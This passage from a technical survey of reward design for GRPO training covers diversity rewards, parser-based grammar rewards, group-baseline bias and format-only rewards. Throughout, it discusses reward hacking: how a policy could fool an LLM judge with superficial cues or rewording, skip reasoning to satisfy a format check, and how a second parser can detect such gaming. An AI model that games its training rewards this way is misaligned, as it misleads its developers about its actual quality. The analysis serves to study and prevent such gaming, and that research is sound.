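$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\text{qual}} & R_{\text{qual}} < 2/3 \\ R_{\text{qual}} + R_{\text{div}} & R_{\text{qual}} \ge 2/3 \end{cases}$$

The quality score is the share of three tests the story passes. The tests check that the story follows the prompt, reaches an ending, and leaves out remarks about itself such as "Here is your story". A story below the threshold still earns credit for each test it passes, so training rewards improvement even before the story qualifies for the diversity reward.

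A threshold of 2/3 lets a story receive the diversity reward after failing one test, even the test of whether it follows the prompt. An off-topic story with a diversity score of 0.8 would earn 1.47, while a story that passed all three tests with a diversity score of 0.4 would earn 1.40. The off-topic story earns more whenever its diversity score is more than 1/3 higher. Requiring all three passes would prevent this, but would also withhold the diversity reward from stories with a minor fault. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos tried both thresholds on a validation set and chose 2/3 because it gave the higher combined reward.

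Stories rarely went off-topic after training. The share of Llama stories that followed the prompt fell only from 99.7% to 98.1%, while the share with a proper ending rose from 72.6% to 98.5%. The original model already followed prompts almost perfectly, so the policy had few off-topic stories to learn from.

The average diversity reward on test prompts rose from 0.378 to 0.705, but these scores use the same kind of labels the model trained on. Average embedding distance, which was not part of the reward, rose from 0.125 to 0.226, compared with 0.297 for stories written by people.

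Three raters also compared the method with two others by scoring sets of five stories for each of 30 prompts, on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave the DIVLM stories 4.02 for quality and 3.87 for diversity. Diversified DPO, an earlier method that inspired Diversified GRPO, scored 1.79 and 2.95. Only 1.7% of its stories were complete, but they had the highest embedding distance of any method, 0.236, so choosing by embedding distance alone would have selected the method with the worst stories.

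### How a policy could earn the labels

Each label covers only one aspect of a story, and nothing in the diversity reward compares plots, so two stories can differ in all four ways and still have the same plot. For example, a policy could write about a stranger who returns a lost key, once as a somber fantasy and once as a humorous romance, with new names each time. The new names account for a quarter of the diversity reward, although NoveltyBench's labelers would not have counted new names alone as a difference.

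The judge's decisions could also depend on superficial cues. A dragon in the first paragraph might be enough for a fantasy label, and a joke at the end might change the tone label. One of the nine genres is "other", for mixed or unusual stories, so a muddled story that passed the quality tests could be labeled "other" and receive full credit for a rare genre.

On 100 stories, the judge agreed with human labels 82.7% of the time for genre, 81.7% for tone and 91.7% for style. Human annotators agreed with each other about as often. The judge's agreement with humans might not hold for text written to exploit it, as with the earlier similarity models and classifiers. Human raters gave the trained model's output high diversity scores, so the model is unlikely to have changed only superficial cues. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos report no gaming of the genre, style or tone labels.

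### Scores against gibberish

Random text easily counts as unique, so designers often add a separate test to catch it. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos give a fixed reward of −1 to any story with fewer than 50 words, too many repeated words, or stray formatting code. A story also gets −1 if the judge marks it as incoherent or ungrammatical. The 50-word minimum would have ruled out most of the fragments that the model learned to write with Diversified GRPO, but it would make no sense for a prompt that asks for a single name.

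Automated red teaming, which trains one model to write prompts that make another misbehave, has the same difficulty, and some reward designs there include a gibberish score. Others restrict the novelty term to style, so that prompts aren't rewarded for drifting from their assigned goal. This restriction suits red teaming because the substance of the prompt is supposed to stay fixed, but it would be wrong for most of the tasks above, where answers should differ in substance.

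A gibberish score detects broken text but not fluent text on the wrong subject. A policy can also learn to game this score, as it can other automatic scores, so a designer needs a way to tell when this happens.

### Checking one parser against another

*SAGA* (Fakharzadehjahromy, Wiman and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect such gaming. The researchers wanted to improve the grammar of language models in Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic, for which human ratings are scarce. Their reward comes mainly from a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence and may reject sentences that don't fit its rules. A smaller part rewards varied vocabulary within each text, which discourages the model from repeating one safe sentence.

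In SAGA, the model writes several continuations of a few opening words. The method pairs the highest-scoring continuation with a much weaker one and trains the model to prefer the higher-scoring of the two. GRPO works differently, but under either method the model could exploit the parser by writing text that the parser accepts and a reader would not.

To detect this, the researchers use another parser, Stanza, which has different training data and never contributes to the reward. They run both parsers on the model's responses to the same held-out prompts and calculate

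$$\text{gap} = p - (0.6\,c + 0.4\,d)$$

where $p$ is the share of sentences that the training parser accepts and $c$ is the share that Stanza accepts. The last term, $d$, measures how deeply nested the sentences are, on a scale from 0 to 1. A gap above 0.20 flags the model for possible reward hacking. Two other checks flag a model if its vocabulary score drops by more than 0.10 or if more than 15% of its four-word sequences are repeats.

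In Danish, the gap was 0.15 after one round of SAGA and 0.10 after two. A model trained on the parser's score alone, without the vocabulary term, had a gap above 0.20. Its vocabulary score fell clearly, from 0.903 to 0.831, but not enough to trigger the vocabulary check. The comparison between parsers did flag the model.

The threshold of 0.20 is somewhat arbitrary because the formula subtracts a quality score from an acceptance rate. If both parsers accepted every sentence, the gap would still be 0.16 at $d = 0.6$ and 0.24 at $d = 0.4$. In the second case, the check would flag the model for writing simple sentences. A rise in the gap during training would be more informative than its absolute size.

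The threshold didn't work for Icelandic. Stanza's Icelandic parser had learned from historical texts, and the gap was already 0.465 before training. Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues instead flagged a model if its success rate rose with the training parser but fell below the original model's with Stanza.

| Icelandic model | Success with training parser | Success with Stanza | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
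| Before training | 70.4% | 75.8% | – |
| GRPO | 74.8% | 74.8% | Yes |
| sDPO, another method that samples during training | 82.7% | 71.8% | Yes |
| SAGA, one round | 88.7% | 80.3% | No |
| SAGA, two rounds | 85.4% | 72.0% | No |

The evidence against sDPO is fairly strong, because it gained 12.3 points on the training parser but lost 4.0 on Stanza. The evidence against GRPO is much weaker, because a one-point loss on 400 prompts amounts to four responses. The second round of SAGA also fits the rule if compared with the original model, although the researchers did not flag this. They describe the second round as a sign that training should have stopped after the first, because both success rates fell after that.

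In a further check, native speakers preferred the continuations from SAGA's first Icelandic round to the original model's in 80% of comparisons, excluding ties.

The same idea could apply to a uniqueness reward. A designer could train with one strategy judge and count strategies with a second judge that never affects the reward. If the number of strategies per group kept rising under the training judge but not under the second, the policy would probably be learning to make familiar solutions look new.

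The check depends on the two judges making different mistakes, so they shouldn't share training labels as DARLING's and NoveltyBench's classifiers did. But very different judges may disagree from the start, as the Icelandic parsers did. Even good agreement is evidence only about what both judges measure. Both parsers, for example, would accept a grammatical sentence about the wrong subject.

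## How the group average distorts a uniqueness reward

A uniqueness reward can fail even if it measures difference perfectly and the policy never games it, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. Gao and colleagues prove that when a response's reward depends on the rest of its group, this subtraction also rewards the response for lowering the others' scores. An unusual response raises the others' uniqueness scores, so GRPO partly penalizes the difference that the reward was meant to encourage.

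### What the subtraction does

For most rewards, subtracting the group average only reduces noise. One response being correct doesn't affect whether the others are, so the rest of the group is a fair baseline. Bay and Yearick conclude from this that dividing by the standard deviation is the only step in GRPO that changes what the method optimizes.

That conclusion doesn't carry over to a uniqueness reward, as the following steps show for a group of $G$ responses.

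1. The group average includes the response's own reward. Separating that reward from the others gives

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j} r_j = \frac{G-1}{G}\left(r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j\right)$$

2. The other responses are random, so what matters in the long run is the average over many groups. Let $\mathrm{own}(y)$ be the average reward that a response $y$ earns for itself. Let $\mathrm{ext}(y)$ be the average total reward of the other $G-1$ responses when $y$ is in their group. The average advantage of $y$ is then

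$$\frac{G-1}{G}\left(\mathrm{own}(y) - \frac{1}{G-1}\,\mathrm{ext}(y)\right)$$

3. The factor in front is the same for every response, so it changes only the size of the update.

4. With an ordinary reward, $\mathrm{ext}(y)$ is also the same for every response. Subtracting a constant from every score has no effect on the average update, so only $\mathrm{own}(y)$ matters.

5. With a uniqueness reward, $\mathrm{ext}(y)$ is higher for unusual responses, and GRPO gives it a weight of $-1/(G-1)$.

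If the designer wants to maximize the group's average reward, the weight on $\mathrm{ext}(y)$ should be +1. Making $y$ more likely affects both its own reward and the rewards of the responses sampled with it, so its full contribution is $\mathrm{own}(y) + \mathrm{ext}(y)$. Without subtracting the group average, the weight would be 0.

Gao and colleagues argue that crediting each response only for its own reward would justify giving the other responses' rewards a weight of 0, but never a negative weight. They compare GRPO to a zero-sum tournament, in which a lower average among the other responses helps a response as much as a higher score of its own.

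Giving every response the same score for the whole group's variety doesn't solve the problem. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) point out in *Sample What You Say* that all the advantages would then be zero.

### How much of the bonus remains

Suppose the reward is quality plus a bonus for a response's average distance from the others. Distance is mutual, so when one response moves away from the group, the others' combined bonus rises by as much as its own. The full effect is therefore twice the response's own bonus. GRPO counts the response's own share once and subtracts $1/(G-1)$ of the others' share, which leaves

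$$\frac{1 - \frac{1}{G-1}}{2} = \frac{G-2}{2(G-1)}$$

of the intended weight. This is 0 for two responses, 1/3 for four and 3/7 for eight. It approaches 1/2 in very large groups but never reaches it.

For this kind of reward, a designer can compensate by multiplying the bonus by 3 in groups of four or by 7/3 in groups of eight. No multiplier helps in groups of two. Gao and colleagues also prove that no multiplier fully corrects a bonus that depends on quality, such as the product of quality and distance in DARLING.

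The lost weight matters only if something competes with the bonus. In GAPO, the method of Anschel and colleagues, every valid answer has the same quality, so even a halved bonus still favors an even spread. This helps explain why GAPO worked despite the bias.

### Two responses

Groups of two show the problem most clearly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends 8 to 16 responses per prompt, but some trainers use two because it takes less computation. Let the reward be

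$$r_i = q_i(1 + \lambda d)$$

where $q_i$ is the quality of response $i$, $d$ is the distance between the two responses, from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ is the diversity weight. Both responses have the same distance, so subtracting the average reward gives

$$A_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(q_1 - q_2)(1 + \lambda d), \qquad A_2 = -A_1$$

If the qualities are equal, both advantages are zero at any distance. The table uses a diversity weight of 2.

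| Two responses | Qualities | Distance | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different good answers | 0.8, 0.8 | 1 | 2.4, 2.4 | 0, 0 |
| Copies of one good answer | 0.8, 0.8 | 0 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0, 0 |
| Different, one slightly better | 0.8, 0.7 | 1 | 2.4, 2.1 | +0.15, −0.15 |

The different answers get three times the reward of the copies, but GRPO compares responses only within a group, so this gap does not affect the update.

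Raising the diversity weight makes the problem worse. In the last row, a weight of 0 would give advantages of ±0.05, and a weight of 4 would give ±0.25. The bonus enlarges the update in favor of the better answer, especially when the two answers are far apart. Training therefore removes variety fastest from the prompts whose answers still vary. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't help, because even a tiny difference in quality then produces advantages of +1 and −1.

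### Team-GRPO

Gao and colleagues' correction, Team-GRPO, measures what each response adds to the group:

$$A_i = R - \frac{G}{G-1}\,R_{-i}$$

Here $R$ is the group's total reward, and $R_{-i}$ is the total the other responses would earn without response $i$ in the group. The result is $G$ times how much response $i$ changes the group's average reward. Because $R_{-i}$ doesn't depend on response $i$, subtracting it reduces noise without adding bias.

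The correction takes little extra compute when the reward uses distances between pairs of responses. The trainer has already calculated those distances, so it can leave out one response at a time and add up the rewards again without running another model. If a judge has to score the whole group together, Team-GRPO needs $G$ extra judgments per group.

In a group of two, removing one response leaves no distance to measure, so Team-GRPO estimates the expected total from the remaining response's quality and from averages over other prompts. Team-GRPO's updates are also somewhat noisier. In an exact calculation for groups of 4, 8 and 16, their variance was 1.1 to 2.1 times that of a standard method that compares each response with the average of the others. Using more prompts per step reduces this noise but does not reduce GRPO's bias.

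Gao and colleagues checked the theory on Qwen3.5-9B, using prompts with four possible answers worth 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Each response also earned a bonus equal to the share of the other responses in its group that gave a different answer. The average rewards in the last column can be calculated from the shares.

| Training method | Answer worth 1 | Worth 0.5 | Worth 0.2 | Worth 0 | Average reward |
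|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, groups of two | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| GRPO, groups of four | 87.8% | 12.2% | 0% | 0% | 1.15 |
| GRPO, groups of eight | 79.7% | 20.3% | 0% | 0% | 1.22 |
| GRPO, groups of four, bonus tripled | 53.8% | 28.6% | 13.0% | 4.6% | 1.32 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of two | 54.1% | 28.5% | 13.6% | 3.8% | 1.32 |

The trained model gave each answer about as often as the theory predicted. When trained with GRPO in groups of two, it gave the best answer every time, even when the researchers raised the bonus fivefold. Tripling the bonus in groups of four produced nearly the same policy as Team-GRPO, as the formula implies.

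### Open-ended answers

For a more realistic test, Gao and colleagues trained the same model on 4,000 open-ended prompts from real users. They measured quality with a reward model and distance with text embeddings, and set the diversity weight to 2. They repeated each run three times and tested the models on 400 NoveltyBench prompts, sampling ten responses to each. Utility adds up the quality of the responses that don't repeat an earlier one, with less weight on later responses.

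| Qwen3.5-9B | Distinct answers | Utility | Quality of first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.33 | 4.01 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, groups of two | 2.65 | 3.44 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of two | 4.56 | 4.61 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, groups of eight | 3.51 | 4.12 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of eight | 4.55 | 4.68 | 8.70 |

With groups of two, GRPO improved individual responses but reduced variety so much that utility fell below the untrained model's. When asked for a random prime between 1 and 50, the model trained with GRPO answered 23 in seven of ten samples, while the one trained with Team-GRPO named six different primes. With larger groups, GRPO reduced variety less, but the trained model still gave fewer distinct answers than the untrained one.

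Team-GRPO mainly preserved existing variety, raising the number of distinct answers only slightly, from 4.33 to 4.56. Its higher utility came mostly from better answers.

GRPO moved the model further from its starting point than Team-GRPO did, which alone might have reduced variety. When the researchers compared checkpoints that had moved equally far, Team-GRPO still produced 1.12 more distinct answers in groups of two and 0.72 more in groups of eight. They also had Claude Sonnet 5.5 group and score the responses to 100 of the prompts. It counted 4.09 distinct answers before training, 2.27 after GRPO in groups of two and 4.36 after Team-GRPO.

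The runs with other diversity weights broadly fit the prediction that a larger bonus speeds up collapse. In groups of two under GRPO, the run with a weight of 0.25 ended with an average embedding distance of 0.193 and 3.10 distinct answers, compared with 0.186 and 3.19 at a weight of 1, and 0.147 and 2.65 at a weight of 2. Most of the loss therefore came between weights of 1 and 2. Under Team-GRPO, larger weights increased the distance, from 0.166 at a weight of 0.25 to 0.249 at 2.

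### Matching survey answers

The bias is more damaging when the goal is to reproduce the spread of opinion in a population. Gao and colleagues used GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions with the distribution of answers in each of many countries. The model had to answer as a randomly selected adult from a given country. Its reward for an answer was twice that answer's share in the survey, minus the share of the other responses in the group that gave the same answer. On average, this reward is highest when the distribution of the model's answers matches the survey's.

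The error below is the sum of squared differences between the model's shares and the survey's, on 510 questions the model had not seen in training. It was 0.20 before training.

| Group size | GRPO | Team-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

In groups of two responses, the penalty for repeating an answer cancels out, and GRPO favors the most popular answer. On 97% of the test items, at least 90% of the model's samples gave the same answer. Larger groups prevented this collapse but still gave the most popular answer too large a share. If the true shares were 45%, 30%, 15% and 10%, the theory predicts that GRPO in groups of eight would settle at 67.5%, 32.5%, 0% and 0%.

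Arabi and colleagues had already found a special case of this bias. Their method corrects most of the distortion by doubling the penalty for repeated answers. Subtracting the group average still pushes the policy slightly toward fewer answers, but they calculate that this misplaces at most 1.6% of the probability in groups of 64. In Gao and colleagues' survey test, Arabi and colleagues' method had an error of 0.10 in groups of four and 0.07 in groups of eight, so the full correction had no clear advantage in groups of eight.

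### Why DARLING still gained variety

These results seem to conflict with Li and colleagues' results for DARLING, though the two experiments differed in several ways. DARLING used a group-dependent reward with GRPO's subtraction of the group average, and it produced more distinct answers than training on quality alone.

| | Li and colleagues | Gao and colleagues, GRPO runs |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3.5-9B |
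| Group size | 8 | 2 or 8 |
| Measure of difference | Same-or-different classifier | Embedding distance |
| Reward | Quality × uniqueness | Quality × (1 + 2 × distance) |
| Distinct answers before training | 5.28 | 4.33 |
| Distinct answers after training | 5.49 | 2.65 or 3.51 |

Group size explains much of the conflict, because the bonus disappears completely only in groups of two, and DARLING used eight. DARLING's gain also looks largest when compared with quality-only GRPO. Compared with the untrained 8-billion-parameter model, DARLING added only 0.21 distinct answers. A weakened bonus could prevent a collapse in variety without adding much. The 70-billion-parameter model, however, rose from a starting point of 2.95 to 4.26.

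DARLING's reward also discourages repeated answers more strongly. A response that matches all the others gets no reward, while under Gao and colleagues' reward it still gets a third of the maximum for its quality.

How close GRPO can get to Team-GRPO's group reward also depends on how difference is measured. Gao and colleagues calculated that, in groups of eight, GRPO could reach 93% of that reward with a same-or-different measure like DARLING's, but only 70% with continuous distances and finely graded quality.

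Runs by Albalak and colleagues on Qwen3-8B, also with eight responses per group, complicate this explanation. DARLING raised the number of distinct answers among 64 samples from 18.1 to only 20.5, while Diversified GRPO, which rewards embedding distance, roughly doubled it. Diversified GRPO's quality score varied so little that even a weakened diversity bonus could probably determine the update. None of these experiments changed only the estimator while keeping DARLING's classifier and reward, so it is unknown how much variety DARLING loses to the bias in practice.

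*Poly-EPO* provides a closer comparison in mathematics. Its method scores each set of responses by multiplying their average correctness by the share of distinct strategies, then gives each response the average score of the sets that contain it. This avoids the bias but requires sampling more responses than a set contains. The comparison run used GRPO with an added diversity bonus from the same strategy judge. The number of strategies among correct answers stayed roughly flat in that run but rose steadily under the set-based method. The bias may have contributed to this difference, but the runs don't isolate its effect because they also differed in whether the diversity term was added or multiplied.

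### A different failure from gaming

DARLING rewarded new word sequences, and the model gamed the reward by changing language. In the NoveltyBench runs, GRPO rewarded distance between responses, but the responses moved closer together. The update was steering the policy away from the diversity bonus, so the policy wasn't exploiting it.

A designer can distinguish gaming from a distorting estimator by tracking the measured difference during training. If it rises while independent judges find no more variety, the policy is probably gaming the measure. If it falls even though the reward favors it, the estimator is a likely cause, especially in small groups. A drop can also mean the bonus is too small, but then raising its weight should help.

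A better classifier can stop a policy from earning credit for rewording, but in groups of two, GRPO's advantages would still not depend on whether equally good answers differ. Team-GRPO corrects the update, but it will still optimize a flawed reward if given one.

### Would the correction encourage gaming?

The formulas suggest that restoring the bonus's full weight would strengthen the incentive to game a weak distance measure. Suppose two answers of quality 0.8 differ only in wording, but the measure wrongly gives them a distance of 0.5. With a diversity weight of 2, this raises the group's total reward from 1.6 to 3.2. GRPO still gives both answers an advantage of zero, but Team-GRPO credits the rewording. In groups of eight, GRPO keeps 3/7 of a simple distance bonus, so restoring the full weight would make the incentive 7/3 times as strong.

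The correction can also remove the protection against bad outliers that multiplication gave. In the earlier group of four, three responses were copies of a correct answer and the fourth was different, and each response's reward was its correctness times its uniqueness. The table gives the advantages under both methods.

| Fourth response | GRPO: each copy | GRPO: fourth response | Team-GRPO: each copy | Team-GRPO: fourth response |
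|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, by a different method | −0.17 | +0.50 | −0.67 | +2.00 |
| Off-topic | +0.08 | −0.25 | −0.33 | +1.00 |

The off-topic response scores zero, but without it the three copies would have zero uniqueness and the whole group would score zero. Team-GRPO therefore makes the off-topic response more likely. A policy that can produce only one correct answer would average zero if it always repeated that answer, but 0.25 if it went off-topic half the time. This flaw is in the reward itself, but it doesn't show under GRPO, which compares the off-topic response with groupmates that always score at least as well.

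Some methods deliberately reward wrong answers for being different. *Poly-EPO* argues that a model should keep exploring a promising method even if its first attempts fail, and the paper's formula can give such attempts a positive advantage. This approach improved pass@k, whereas rewarding wrong answers for difference badly damaged accuracy in Hu, Zhang and colleagues' DIVER experiments. One likely reason for the contrasting results is that Poly-EPO's set-based reward is zero unless the set contains a correct answer, so groups with only wrong answers have no effect. The formula would still reward nonsense in a group with some correct answers if the judge counted the nonsense as a new strategy.

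Gao and colleagues did not test whether Team-GRPO increases gaming. Their main runs show little sign of it, since first responses were better than before training and an independent judge found more variety than under GRPO. But those runs used a moderate diversity weight and a model that could already give several good answers to most prompts. They report that embedding distance rose further, to 0.293, at a weight of 4, but they give no benchmark scores for that run. Distance was part of the reward, so it can't show whether the extra variety was useful.

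A designer could reduce the risk from outliers by counting the difference between two responses only when both pass a quality gate, as Hu, Jia and colleagues do in ExTra. An off-topic response would then add nothing to the others' uniqueness.

Another option is to credit each response only for its own reward, using a version of the estimator that Gao and colleagues also provide. If quality and uniqueness scores are multiplied, a worthless response then could not gain by making the others look unusual. The loss in group reward may be small, because in their exact calculations for a DARLING-style reward, this approach reached 98% of what Team-GRPO achieved. It would still reward rewording if a weak measure of uniqueness counted it as a new answer.

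## Rewarding format alone, and the correct tags around wrong answers

A format reward avoids the bias of group-dependent rewards, but it can still fail because it scores a response's layout and ignores most of its content. When researchers trained models on format alone, accuracy collapsed in one experiment and in another rose almost as much as it did under a reward for correct answers.

### A typical format check

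A simple check for a mathematics problem works like this:

```
if the response has a reasoning block followed by an answer block,
and the answer block contains a number:
    format reward = 1
otherwise:
    format reward = 0
```

The program finds the blocks by their opening and closing tags. One well-known practice problem asks how much Janet earns each day if her ducks lay 16 eggs, she uses seven, and she sells the rest for $2 each. The answer is $18. Suppose a response has "Let me think about this carefully" in its reasoning block and 5 in its answer block. It earns full format credit even though it contains no useful reasoning and the answer is wrong.

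Designers often split this credit into several parts. Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, trained models on GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems that includes Janet's ducks. A response earned 2.0 points for a correct answer, 0.5 each for having all the tags, following the expected structure and giving a numeric answer, and 0.1 each for a non-empty reasoning block and a non-empty answer block. The invented response above would earn 1.7 of a possible 3.7 points. Stricter rules could test what the reasoning block contains.

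In *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026), a 0.5-billion-parameter model followed one required template in 99.5% of its responses after GRPO training, but none of its answers exactly matched the reference on any of three datasets. The model may have been too small for the task, so this result doesn't show that the format reward harmed it.

### A small model that lost its accuracy

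In 2026 a researcher built an open testbed to compare rewards on one small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The model trained on 100 GSM8K problems, generating eight responses of up to 512 tokens for each problem. The prompt included instructions to work step by step and put the final answer in answer tags. Each run lasted 100 training steps, used a single random seed, and included a test on 50 problems every 20 steps.

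One run rewarded format alone. The researcher measured accuracy separately by comparing the last number in each response with the correct answer.

| Training step | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format compliance | 0.438 | 0.968 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Accuracy | 0.228 | 0.060 | 0.037 | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.025 |

The researcher points out that once nearly every response follows the format, the advantages vanish and nothing protects accuracy. This explains why accuracy never recovered, but not why it fell, because more than four-fifths of the loss came in the first 20 steps, when responses still differed in format and so still gave a training signal.

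A more likely cause is that the model learned to skip its reasoning. A quick guess is easy to format correctly, while a long solution can reach the token limit before the answer tags. This is an inference, because the scores don't show what the model wrote, but *FrameThinker* (2025) describes the same behavior in a model that can request more frames of a long video before it answers. A format reward about as large as the accuracy reward taught that model to answer immediately, even with a random guess. Requesting frames risked a format error and a reward of zero. The researchers removed the format reward.

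In the testbed, adding a reward for accuracy prevented the collapse. With a weight of 0.7 on accuracy and 0.3 on format, compliance rose from 0.390 to 0.838 and accuracy from 0.258 to 0.325. Rewarding accuracy alone raised accuracy about as much, to 0.335, but compliance fell to 0.062.

The format-only model scores higher than the original on format compliance but lower on accuracy, so the two measures are a hackable pair as Skalse and colleagues define the term.

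### Mathematics models that improved

Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, also trained models on format alone. Their reward is 1 if the response contains a valid mathematical expression in a box, and 0 otherwise. A response that boxes the number 1 passes on any question, while an empty box or a malformed expression such as "x +* 2" fails.

Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which they trained on 17,000 competition problems. For about 15 steps, accuracy rose as fast under the format reward as under a reward for correct answers. By then the model had made roughly 85% of its total improvement. Accuracy in the format-only run then stayed almost flat, even after 100 steps.

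The table gives average percentage accuracy on three sets of competition problems. The last column is the gain from the format reward divided by the gain from the correctness reward.

| Model | Before training | Format only | Correctness | Format gain as share of correctness gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 41.0 | 43.1 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 51.6 | 53.0 | 91% |
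| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 62.6 | 64.5 | 77% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.2 | 13.1 | 101% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with extra mathematics training | 18.7 | 30.4 | 38.7 | 59% |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 27.7 | 32.9 | 44% |

A reward that checks only format can teach a model to finish its solution, put the answer where a program will find it, and stop, but it can't teach the model which answers are right. Before this training, the 7-billion-parameter model often repeated itself, sometimes writing one box after another. It stopped doing this within 15 steps. The model could already solve most of the problems given enough tries. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, its pass@64 was 94.0% both before and after format-only training.

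Another comparison, on MATH500, helps separate better formatting from better mathematics. Format-only training raised compliance from 87.3% to 96.3% and accuracy from 61.7% to 70.1%. Assuming only properly boxed answers could count as correct, about three-quarters of the accuracy gain came from better compliance, and the share of boxed answers that were correct rose from 71% to 73%. The correctness reward raised that share to 78%.

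These figures come from random sampling. With *greedy decoding*, where the model always chooses its most likely next token, the untrained model scored only 50.8% on the same problems and the format-trained one 72.6%. The gain was therefore 21.8 points with greedy decoding, compared with 8.4 with random sampling, mostly because the untrained model scored much lower with greedy decoding.

Xin and colleagues got almost the same result, 71.3% accuracy, without GRPO by finetuning the model on its own correctly formatted responses. Finetuning it on reference solutions instead lowered accuracy to 51.3%.

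Qwen models also improve under rewards that carry even less information. According to *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 19.8 points on MATH500 when rewarded only for including a box, 15.8 when rewarded at random, and 24.6 when rewarded for correct answers. Other popular open models, including Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, didn't respond this way. Part of Xin and colleagues' gain may therefore have little to do with format, at least for the Qwen models.

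Correctness training also does more than teach a model to box its answers. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), a reward for any readable answer raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on MATH500 by about 29 points. Rewarding correct answers to a single problem produced a model that used boxes about as often but scored 7.4 points higher.

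Xin and colleagues tried to get past the plateau by adding a length reward that peaks at half the token limit and applies only if the format is correct. The 7-billion-parameter model's average rose to 56.8, compared with 53.0 when correctness was rewarded. More than half of that difference comes from two more correct answers on a 30-problem test. Xin and colleagues also warn that models may exploit a length reward by repeating themselves. In one published response, the model repeatedly derives the same invalid solution to a problem about dog walkers, each time writing that it will solve the problem step by step.

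### Why the two results differ

| | Small-model testbed | Xin and colleagues' main model |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
| Problems | Grade-school word problems | Competition mathematics |
| Required format | Answer tags | Box with a valid expression |
| Compliance before training | 43.8% | 87.3% |
| How accuracy was measured | Last number in the response | Answer found by an extraction library |
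| Accuracy before and after | 22.8% to 2.5% | 61.7% to 70.1% |

The most important difference is probably which responses had the right format to begin with. A format reward makes correctly formatted responses more likely, along with whatever else they have in common. For the mathematics model, a missing or broken box often meant a repetitive or unfinished solution, so rewarding the format also made good solutions more likely.

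In the testbed, the format reward favored a less accurate group of responses from the start. Of 500 responses from the untrained model, 140 gave the right answer, but a program that looked only inside the tags found just 44 of them. The model used the tags in roughly 43% of its responses, so only about a fifth of the tagged responses were correct, compared with about a third of the others.

That alone would have lowered accuracy to about 20%. Since accuracy fell to 2.5%, the model must also have changed what it wrote inside or before the tags. A model that size needs to write out its steps to get even simple problems right, so skipping them would hurt its accuracy.

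The accuracy measures also differ. In the testbed, a model couldn't raise its score just by learning to use the tags, because the program took the last number wherever it appeared. In Xin and colleagues' work, the score could rise when the model learned to present an answer more clearly. The starting model matters too, and Xin and colleagues expect their approach to help little when the model is weak at the task. These conditions all changed together, so the comparison can't show how much each one contributed.

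### How much weight should format get?

Most designers reward format and correctness together, so they have to decide how much weight to give each. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested several weightings in *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models*, using problems such as managing a warehouse's stock over many weeks. Dynamic programming solves such problems by working out the best decision at each stage. The model reads a description of the problem in words and writes a program that calculates the answer.

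Their format reward requires the program to run and return a result of the right type. This is stricter than checking for tags, but a program can pass and still solve the wrong problem. A program that passes earns the format weight $w$, and a correct answer earns the remaining $1-w$.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on worked examples, then with GRPO at each weight, and tested it on 90 easy and 42 hard problems.

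| Format weight | Easy | Hard | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 40.0% | 21.4% | 34.1% |
| 0 | 46.7% | 31.0% | 41.7% |
| 0.05 | 61.1% | 33.3% | 52.3% |
| 0.2 | 66.7% | 40.5% | 58.3% |
| 0.3 | 62.2% | 35.7% | 53.8% |
| 0.5 | 53.3% | 38.1% | 48.5% |

A small format reward helps because it gives the model something to learn from when every answer in a group is wrong. Such a group has no effect when the weight is 0, but with any positive weight, programs that run score higher than programs that crash. The weight then cancels out, as it did for DIVER's bonus, so the push toward code that runs is as strong at 0.05 as at 0.5. This may explain why raising the weight from 0 to 0.05 brought such a large gain.

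The size of the weight matters in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers from programs that run, and programs that crash. If $c$ responses are correct and $f$ crash, a wrong answer from a working program gets a positive advantage when

$$w > \frac{c}{c+f}$$

This happens at a weight of 0.5 whenever crashes outnumber correct answers, and at 0.2 only when there are more than four crashes for every correct answer. The table shows the advantages, divided by the standard deviation, for an invented group with one correct answer, four wrong answers from working programs and three crashes.

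| Format weight | Correct | Runs, but wrong | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| 0.2 | +2.52 | −0.08 | −0.73 |
| 0.5 | +1.89 | +0.38 | −1.13 |

Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline at 0.5 to reward hacking, arguing that the model writes simple programs to collect the easy format credit instead of working through the problem. The formula creates that incentive, but lower accuracy alone doesn't show that the model learned to exploit it.

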